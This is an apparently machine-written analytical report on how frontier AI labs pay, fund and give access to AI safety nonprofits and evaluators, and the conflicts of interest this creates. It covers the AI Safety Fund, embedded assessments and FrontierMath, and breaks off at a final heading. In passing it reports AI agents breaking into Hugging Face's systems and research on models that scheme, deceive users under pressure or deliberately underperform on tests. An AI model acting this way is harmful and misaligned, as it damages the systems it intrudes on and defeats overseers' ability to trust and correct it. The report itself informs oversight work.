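# Payments from frontier AI labs to AI safety nonprofits: evidence of value and conflict of interest

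## What labs pay for, and whom they pay

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, develop the most capable general AI models. Some pay outside groups to test their models or study the dangers of AI. Many of these groups are safety nonprofits, meaning charities or nonprofit research groups that work to reduce severe risks from AI. This work will probably increase. In late September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

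A lab's payment to a safety nonprofit may be a sign that the nonprofit's work is good, because the lab knows its own models better than any outsider does and is spending its own money. But the payment may also create a conflict of interest, because the lab is often the party whose faults the nonprofit ought to find.

Donors rely on indirect signs of this sort because they cannot measure how much a safety nonprofit reduces risk. Someone who pays for mosquito nets can count the nets, and researchers can compare malaria deaths in villages with and without them. A safety nonprofit tries to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened and may never happen. If it never does, nobody can tell how much the nonprofit's work contributed. Donors therefore look at whether labs change their plans after reading a group's reports, whether other researchers use its tests, and who else gives it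 money. Nonprofits encourage this to some degree. On its *Funders* page, the research nonprofit Epoch AI calls every contribution a "vote of confidence". A lab's payment could be a well-informed vote of the same kind if the lab stood to gain only better information from it.

### Four kinds of support

A **commissioned evaluation** is a test or review of a lab's model or practices that the lab orders from an outside group. The lab pays for the review of its own work and chooses the subject, but how much else it decides varies by job. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. In an independent evaluation, the outside team applies its own methods to a question such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. In a methodology review, OpenAI runs the experiment and outside reviewers comment on it. In expert probing, specialists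 try the model on tasks in their own field and answer a survey.

Outside assessors may control little of a study's design, as in the methodology review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked the assessors for recommendations on that procedure. It adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. Few groups outside the labs have the infrastructure to repeat the experiment independently.

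OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in cash, API credits (prepaid use of its models through a programming interface) or both, and states that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline, so an evaluation may be unpaid because the evaluator has a rule against taking payment. A donor can therefore infer little from an unpaid evaluation about how highly OpenAI rates the work.

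Ownership of the work varies by contract. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the outside group may keep the right to use its findings in noncommercial research, or OpenAI may license that right back to it. Either way, the group needs OpenAI's approval before publishing. Sometimes the lab buys the test itself. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 mathematics questions for FrontierMath, a standard set of problems for measuring AI models. OpenAI owns the questions and has access to the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. The holdout lets the test's maker check whether a model's score depends on the buyer having had the answers.

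A **research grant** pays for work that researchers propose, and the results ordinarily remain theirs. The typical project develops a method or a theory and does not evaluate a particular lab, so the payer is seldom under review. OpenAI's $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, fits this description fairly well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the project and runs the selection. Individual projects range from computational complexity to game theory and typically get £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI says that its money does not influence the selection and only lets the institute fund more of the proposals that experts had already vetted.

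Even so, the case is mixed, because OpenAI's money is pooled with other backers' contributions in a fund of more than £27 million, and researchers receive it from the fund rather than from the lab. The institute is also one of the outside bodies OpenAI works with on safety. A lab can keep much more control over who gets its money. For example, OpenAI takes applications from outside researchers for its safety fellowship and offers those it accepts a monthly stipend, computing power and mentorship.

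A **lab-backed fund** is a grant fund that one or more labs contribute to and that pays third parties for research. The main example is the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into it alongside several philanthropies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund's manager, which since 2025 has been the labs' own industry body, chooses the projects. As with other grants, the researchers presumably own what they produce. Some projects may evaluate the contributors' own models, because part of the fund's purpose is to support standardized outside evaluations of frontier models, many of which the contributors make.

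The last kind, **in-kind support**, is free model access, usage credits, computing power or workspace in place of money. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a version it calls "railfree", and access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text the model writes before it answers. All of this support came from the company whose model was under review. METR chose the tests and wrote up the results, but OpenAI decided what access to give, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

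Nobody can test an unreleased model without such access, but METR reports that it uses "significant free tokens" (the units in which labs meter model use) for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. To that extent, the labs are covering an ordinary running cost.

The four kinds also overlap. In an embedded assessment, for example, outside evaluators work inside the lab for weeks or months with an agreed level of access. This is a commissioned evaluation, but the access may be worth more to the evaluator than any fee.

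### The organizations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI agents, which are models that act on a computer with some autonomy. It has recently also studied whether agents take actions that no human intended. Donors supply most of its income, and it accepts no money from AI companies.

Transluce, which describes itself as a non-profit AI lab, builds tools for monitoring AI agents, testing their behaviour and interpreting their inner workings. Developers have used these tools on frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude 4. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests whether models have dangerous knowledge of biology. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20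 business days.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks such as FrontierMath, has the most visible commercial ties to labs of any nonprofit in this group. It lists engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not the amounts. It aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge so that it does not subsidize its partners. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, gives a similar reason for charging labs in *We are committed to transparency*. Epoch AI still relies primarily on donors, including the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which gave it $22.7 million in October 2026 alone.

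AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a US tax-exempt charity, or 501(c)(3). Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before cofounding AVERI, describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. AVERI does not aim to conduct audits itself, apart from pilot projects. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records an exchange in which Brundage said that AVERI took no compensation for one of these pilots, an audit of Google DeepMind.

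The Frontier Model Forum calls itself an "industry non-profit". In mid-2025, its *Membership* listed six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum answers to these companies, and it distributes money through the AI Safety Fund to grantees who study their models. A group's nonprofit status alone is therefore weak evidence that it is independent of the labs.

Several evaluators in this market are not nonprofits. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend), was a nonprofit until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* still described it as a public benefit corporation in late November. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change because the market for its evaluations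 was growing quickly and a nonprofit would find it hard to serve that market at scale. Apollo raised money from investors, began building a product that monitors AI agents, and reserved one board seat for a director independent of the company and its funders, with a second to follow if the board grows. Philanthropic donors still pay for its governance work and some of its research, so Apollo may apply to them for grants even though it now has shareholders.

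In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for embedded assessments with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The announcement calls all four "assessors", though two are nonprofits, one is a public benefit corporation, and Goodfire is a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Goodfire works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, though the company will publish some of what it learns. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, and on the published description he seems right. Anthropic's embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which has an AI business called Faculty.

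### Conflict of interest and independence

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it gains or loses depending on what it reports, whether or not this biases its judgement. Auditors distinguish independence in fact, which means judging without bias, from independence in appearance, which means that a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free to judge that way.

Suppose the seller of a house pays a surveyor to inspect it and gives the report to a buyer. The surveyor hopes for more work from the seller's agent, so he has a conflict of interest before he starts the inspection. If he reports every crack he finds, he is independent in fact but not in appearance, because a sensible buyer who learned who had paid him would wonder whether he had left any out. A surveyor can also appear independent without being so, as when the buyer hires him herself, not knowing that he is an old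 friend of the seller, and he plays down problems with the roof.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an evaluator is independent in fact, so they need it to disclose its ties. METR disclosed in one report that its work with nonpublic models and its free use of AI products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts lab staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in other companies. NPR found that the press releases on Accenture's role as evaluator did not mention this potential conflict. None of this shows that either group has softened a finding, but readers can at least discount METR's reports for the ties it disclosed.

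When OpenAI announced its embedded assessors, critics objected mainly to limits on the assessors' independence and access, not to money. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessing team and chooses which employees they may talk to. The magazine disclosed that its parent organization has sued OpenAI, which gives the magazine its own conflict of interest. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over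 time.

These objections extended to METR, although it takes no lab money. Refusing payment still leaves a conflict of interest, because a lab that dislikes a report can offer less access the next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who holds the independent seat on Apollo's board, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

### Border cases

Some safety nonprofits accept donations from lab employees, who give their own money without their employer having a say. Some employees may even give because they distrust their employer. AVERI's donors include non-executive lab employees, and Brundage says that such people "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, The Decoder reports. But employees often own shares in their company, and a nonprofit that depends on their donations has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Elizabeth Barnes of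 METR once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now cannot accept any donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

A foundation that holds shares in a lab is harder to classify. It can fund the lab's sharpest critic, but its endowment shrinks if the critic's findings hurt the company. A nonprofit can have the same conflict without receiving any payment if it invests in AI companies itself. Epoch AI keeps part of its diversified portfolio in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would enlarge its budget in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it also gives a group that measures AI progress a small financial interest in the industry's success.

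The OpenAI Foundation is the most awkward case because it is a charity but also OpenAI's parent and a large shareholder. A nonprofit that took its grant and then tested OpenAI's models would be reviewing its funder's main asset, which is almost the same as taking OpenAI's own money. If the nonprofit tested only Anthropic's models, outsiders might suspect it of being too harsh, because its funder owns a stake in Anthropic's chief competitor.

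## Commissioned evaluations and their contract terms

A lab that commissions an evaluation chooses the evaluator, agrees on the questions and supplies the model before the evaluator has found anything. Later it reads the draft and decides whether to invite the same group again. The lab can use each of these powers without disputing a finding, and someone who reads only the finished report will see little of how it used them.

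### From the choice of evaluator to the next contract

A lab's first power is to choose the evaluator. When several groups could do a job, the lab can pick the one whose methods it likes best, and outsiders will not learn which groups it passed over. The lab usually chooses the timing as well. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, says in its guidance that developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is sensible advice for a lab acting in good faith, but it lets the lab decide which times those are.

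Uninvited evaluators can test only models the public can already use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the group's assessments from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR labels its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. It labels three assessments of publicly downloadable models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement".

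Next, the two sides agree on the scope. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wants outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. One area is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of some activity adequately. Each safety case rests on specific claims that evidence can test. OpenAI also wants assessors to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, which is more than an ordinary user gets but less than a full view of the system.

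Testing stated claims lets the assessor say plainly whether a claim failed. But the lab writes the claims, so they will not cover a danger that nobody at the lab has thought of. OpenAI seems aware of this, since its document says that access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed". Whether they can do so depends on how much freedom they have to go beyond the agreed questions.

In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI said it offers evaluators money or credits because it wants the assessment ecosystem to be "well-funded and sustainable". The post gives no rates. OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on results excludes a bonus for a clean report, but it does not guarantee further work after an unfavorable one. Evaluators can spend credits only on the lab's own products. Some evaluators, such as METR, refuse any fee, but labs may still give them access and tokens,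 as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have done.

The lab has more power over access than over any other contract term. By default, OpenAI gives assessors models that it intends to release. When it judges that an evaluation needs more, it may provide a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. For GPT-5, some outside groups tested versions with and without safety measures. An evaluator who has only the version with safety measures could mistake a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack for one that is unable to. Other groups read GPT-5's raw chain of thought, where they might find signs that it was deliberately underperforming on a test.

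Evaluators' time and access to data can matter as much as their access to the model. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters reports that the parties first planned a two-day visit. The work took six days over three visits, and the researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

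The three researchers had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With more days and earlier transcripts, the team could have checked more of it by hand. It was up to OpenAI whether to extend the visit and fill the gaps. OpenAI did both, and the researchers praised the access they ended up with.

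Confidentiality clauses restrict what the evaluator may disclose. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published as illustrations, "Confidential Information" includes what the company discloses, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms and conditions of the agreement. An evaluator that signed this clause would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what it had agreed to, presumably including the fee. Another, looser excerpt ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts noncommercial research on versions of a model that the public can already use. Within two years, though, the lab will usually have replaced the model.

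The evaluator also has to show its draft to the lab. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both are good reasons, but the published clause is broader. It requires written approval before any publication and does not list the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse.

A lab can affect a report at this stage without refusing anything. METR and Redwood said they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI also redacted nonpublic information. The researchers stood by their findings and said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. That may well be right, but a change of emphasis can alter what a busy reader concludes even when the findings stay the same.

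The lab also has some control over when findings are published. OpenAI's September principles would give labs time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Computer security researchers commonly give companies this time so that criminals cannot exploit a flaw before it is repaired. That reason for delay is weaker when the finding is about the company's conduct, such as staff ignoring a safety rule, because attackers gain nothing from reading about it.

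OpenAI also summarizes outside assessments in its system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing at release. Many people will therefore first read about a finding in OpenAI's words, although METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published fuller reports.

Finally, the lab decides whether to ask the evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood gave unusually direct evidence of this pressure when they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Their worry was about outside evaluation in general rather than their own next invitation, but either worry benefits a lab that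 prefers gentle reports.

### The October 2026 talks over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with private talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over the evaluators' reports.

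The labs were worried about trade secrets, since an embedded evaluator may see how one company trains its models and then go to work inside a competitor. One of Reuters's sources said the parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Both measures would protect secrets, but an employee may speak less freely about a safety failure when a colleague is in the room, and an evaluator that can work for only one lab at a time depends more heavily on that lab. The details that a lab most wants to redact, such as how it trained a model, may be the ones a reader needs to judge the risk.

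Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. One person familiar with the talks agreed that Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October. But Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides establish a working relationship.

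Under this two-tier arrangement, a new evaluator needs Anthropic's approval for its first reports before it can publish without it, and may reasonably guess that lenient first reports will help. Anthropic can answer that a newcomer is more likely to misunderstand its systems or accidentally reveal a secret. But it could address both risks by correcting errors and redacting secrets, without a right to approve the whole report.

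In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, while the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic classes Faculty as a new firm, Anthropic can block its reports. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report".

OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. This is better for evaluators than the terms in the excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, which required written approval of the whole publication. It is also better than the terms of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the text.

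### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Those talks led at least one lab, OpenAI, to agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it announced on 16 November 2026. Each agreement has its own terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. For the others, the main sources are Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the passages from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements that Zvi reproduces.

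| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from OpenAI | Unclear | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Length | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks | Unclear |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, approved employees | Saved versions, run records and monitoring records from one large training run | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, safety-case documents | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform |
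| OpenAI approves the assessor's staff | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information | Confidential information |
| What the assessor may publish | Two reports, with limits on what employees say in discussions | Findings, after redaction | A report on released models only | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

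The two nonprofits, METR and Transluce, take no fee. It is less clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire, but payment would not be surprising, since both are companies with commercial products and OpenAI's general policy is to offer every assessor compensation. An unpaid assessor can still benefit. For example, OpenAI will pay for the computing Transluce uses. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, so Transluce has a reason to want the first one to go smoothly.

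Apollo is sending a team of six to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them during training, testing or OpenAI's internal use, and whether someone reading a model's reasoning would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults during training.

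Apollo and OpenAI have already published joint research on scheming and on how models behave when they know they are being tested. This gives Apollo's staff useful knowledge of OpenAI's methods. It also means they will be assessing safety training they helped study, at a company they have worked with repeatedly.

Apollo's terms on interviews are the most unusual. It cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the system's records or OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also weakens the main advantage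 of talking to employees, who may know about things that left no record.

Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". Transluce has a similar but more detailed arrangement. It will report what extra access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. These rights are valuable because they make refusals visible, and each refusal does some harm to OpenAI's reputation, but the public still does not see what OpenAI withheld.

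The restriction on internal-only models seems to me the most serious of Transluce's terms.

Transluce will study at least one unreleased OpenAI model but cannot publish results about it. If that model deceives its testers, Transluce can tell the committee but not the public. Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A rule that limits publication to released models could therefore keep some of the most important findings private.

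### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Much of the criticism concerned a September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. Apollo had asked for much the same in a September article, and METR wrote in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

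The critics are right that the assessors' access is limited, and one assessor agrees. Transluce says that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Apollo is one of the two, but if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts its team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably make employees hesitate to report anything awkward.

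OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. Zvi writes that the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration, and that the firings, justified or not, could discourage others from talking to assessors. Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's level of access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". The former employees have their own dispute with OpenAI, so their account of its motives should be treated with some caution, but their description of the assessors' access agrees with what the assessors have published.

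A second objection is to the scope of the assessments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed, which would have surveyed misaligned behaviour broadly. Zvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's September document had asked assessors to examine a version of this question, namely whether staff had followed the conditions of a safety case. Even a lab that sincerely wants such a review can easily put it off beyond the first phase of a programme.

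OpenAI replied in part that critics undervalue the access it has given. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said that assessors get deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company also pointed to the lack of standards and to deeper relationships in future, and told NPR that it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally.

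OpenAI voluntarily allowed these assessments on these terms, and few outsiders have ever seen a lab's training records. It also has a fair reason to treat assessors differently from employees, since an assessor may work with its competitors next. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which presumably address that worry. But while competition is a good reason to keep assessors away from product plans, it is a much weaker reason to limit whom they may ask about a safety test.

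### FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath benchmark from Epoch AI under a contract that prevented Epoch from disclosing its sponsor. OpenAI bought a test rather than a report on a model, but it later used the test's scores to promote its models.

Epoch published the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. It had asked professional mathematicians to write difficult, unpublished problems, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. The first versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Epoch revised the paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

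The acknowledgement attracted little notice until January 2025, when an anonymous contributor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Critics asked whether OpenAI had seen the problems before o3 was tested on them. By then OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions, while its competitors did not.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on the same forum that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians that a lab was paying, and had not named the lab. He called this a mistake and said that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a condition of the deal.

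This silence harmed two groups. Some mathematicians might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, or asked for more money, and they lost the chance to decide. Readers who saw the o3 score in December lacked a fact they needed to interpret it. Both groups should have been told, whether or not OpenAI misused the data.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders could not check this. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally believed the o3 score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation. Even without training on the problems, a developer that can see a test may learn which methods work on it and adjust its system. The holdout set, whose answers OpenAI does not have, is a better safeguard because it does not rely on a promise.

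In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. The December figure could still have been accurate, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems. Epoch published this result a few months after the controversy, which is one piece of evidence that the money had not made it unwilling to embarrass OpenAI. By then, however, the public was watching closely, and silence would have harmed Epoch more than usual.

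Epoch published the clarification that sets out OpenAI's ownership of the questions, and it now lists its engagements with labs. It also said it would try to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying, who would have access to their work and what it was for. Whether it can do so depends on the contracts it signs. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published ten months after the controversy still treated the terms of an agreement as confidential. An evaluator that is offered such a clause and wants to disclose the terms has to negotiate an exception before it starts work, or turn down the job.

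## Research grants and lab-backed funds

Research grants rarely impose terms like those in Epoch AI's FrontierMath contract, which barred Epoch from telling its contributors who was paying. Grant recipients don't have to make a product to the lab's specifications, and they can normally publish without its approval. The AI Safety Fund, the main lab-backed fund, asks applicants to make their results openly available unless doing so would be dangerous or invade someone's privacy.

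A grant funder has most of its control before the work starts, when it decides which subjects to request proposals for and which applicants to fund. It regains some influence when the grant runs out, because a group that wants another grant has a reason to stay on good terms with the funder.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the fund in October 2023. The Packard and McGovern foundations also contributed, as did Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The launch announcement put the total at over $10 million, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts it at $12 million. Neither gives each contributor's share.

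The fund's main purpose was to develop new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities. It also helped the companies keep a promise they had made to the White House earlier in 2023 to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* calls the fund an important part of fulfilling that commitment. The companies would have benefited in this way whichever researchers received the money.

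The Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit, ran the fund at first, but the labs had input even then. An advisory committee that included experts from AI companies supported Meridian's work. *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (Meridian Institute, 2023) said Meridian would draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies.

The first round of grants, in 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $333,000 each. They worked on biosafety tests, methods for assessing dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive AI behaviour. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, these were "solicited grantees", so the fund approached researchers rather than holding an open competition.

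The second round was open to anyone eligible. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity (the letters stand for "request for proposals") offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 to universities, nonprofits, independent researchers and mission-driven companies. Another *RFP* (2024) made the same offer for cybersecurity, and a third *RFP* (2024) offered up to $500,000 for work on AI agents and on telling real media from synthetic. Applications closed in January 2025. The fund received more than 100 proposals and in November 2025 gave 11 of the applicants a little over $5.2 million in total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the recipients and their projects, without individual amounts:

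| Recipient | Kind of organization | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Nonprofit at the time | Monitors for scheming by AI agents |
| California Institute of Technology | University | Detection of "protein mimetic biothreats" |
| Institute for Decentralized AI, part of the Cosmos Institute | Nonprofit | Oversight of networks of AI agents |
| Faculty AI | Company | Automated attacks on models to find biosecurity risks |
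| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | The gap between models' safety and their adversaries |
| FutureHouse | Nonprofit | Benchmarks for experiments designed with AI |
| Morgan State University | University | Human performance in cybersecurity with and without AI |
| Nemesys Insights | Company | A benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people, probably on industrial control systems |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
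| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | University | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers |
| University of Toronto | University | How AI agents use sanctions to regulate one another |

Of the 11 recipients, five were nonprofit research groups when they received the money, four were universities and two were companies. Only three of the nonprofits, Apollo, FAR.AI and SecureBio, work mainly on AI safety or on closely related catastrophic risks. If each of their grants was about the average of $473,000, the three received roughly $1.4 million in total.

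The two rounds come to about $9.2 million. If the fund began with $12 million, at most $2.8 million was left at the end of 2025, before any administrative costs. The balance may be smaller. The Forum's executive director writes in the annual report that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million through its partnership with the fund. The Forum has not published the balance, and in August 2026 its website still listed only two rounds. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

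### From Meridian to the labs' own association

The Meridian Institute (2025) announced in May 2025 (June, according to the Forum) that it was closing because of a financial crisis, which it blamed partly on the funding environment for US nonprofits. The labs therefore do not seem to have pushed Meridian out. The Forum took over the fund after second-round applications had come in.

The change still removed an intermediary between the labs and the fund. When Meridian managed the fund, the Frontier Model Forum described it as "administered independently". The Forum, which depends on membership fees from the companies, now manages it directly. According to the Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024, which Siviq reproduces, each voting member may appoint one director. The annual report lists six directors, one from each member company, most of whom work in policy or public affairs. Amazon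 and Meta have seats, although the Forum does not name them among the fund's contributors.

The tax return lists four of the Forum's five voting directors at that time as independent. On that form, "independent" means roughly that the Forum does not pay them or do business with them, so employees of Anthropic or Microsoft can easily qualify.

A transition notice from the AI Safety Fund, which survives in an unofficial copy of its website, presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. It may well be one, because lab staff know which dangers they can't yet measure, while an outside administrator might pay for a test that no developer could use. But lab staff also know which questions would embarrass their employers, so they have a conflict of interest if they influence which research gets funded.

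Meridian told applicants in its calls for proposals that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not rule out a grant. The Forum did not repeat this when it announced the awards. It said only that a "rigorous review process" had chosen the winners, without naming the reviewers. The Forum can hardly claim independence from its own members, but it could easily state in its next call that their critics are eligible for grants.

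Little evidence so far suggests that the takeover changed who gets funded. The funded projects fit the calls that Meridian issued. One winner, Apollo, had already shown that language models can deceive their users under pressure, a finding developers are unlikely to welcome, and the biosecurity call cited that work as relevant reading. But outsiders cannot compare the 11 winners with the roughly 90 or more proposals that lost. The remaining money will be a better test because the Forum will choose both the topics and the recipients.

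Two of the 11 grantees have since become embedded evaluators at companies that paid into the fund: Faculty at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that the grants led to these appointments. But few groups are qualified, so one that criticizes a lab in one role may risk its income or access in another.

### SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test

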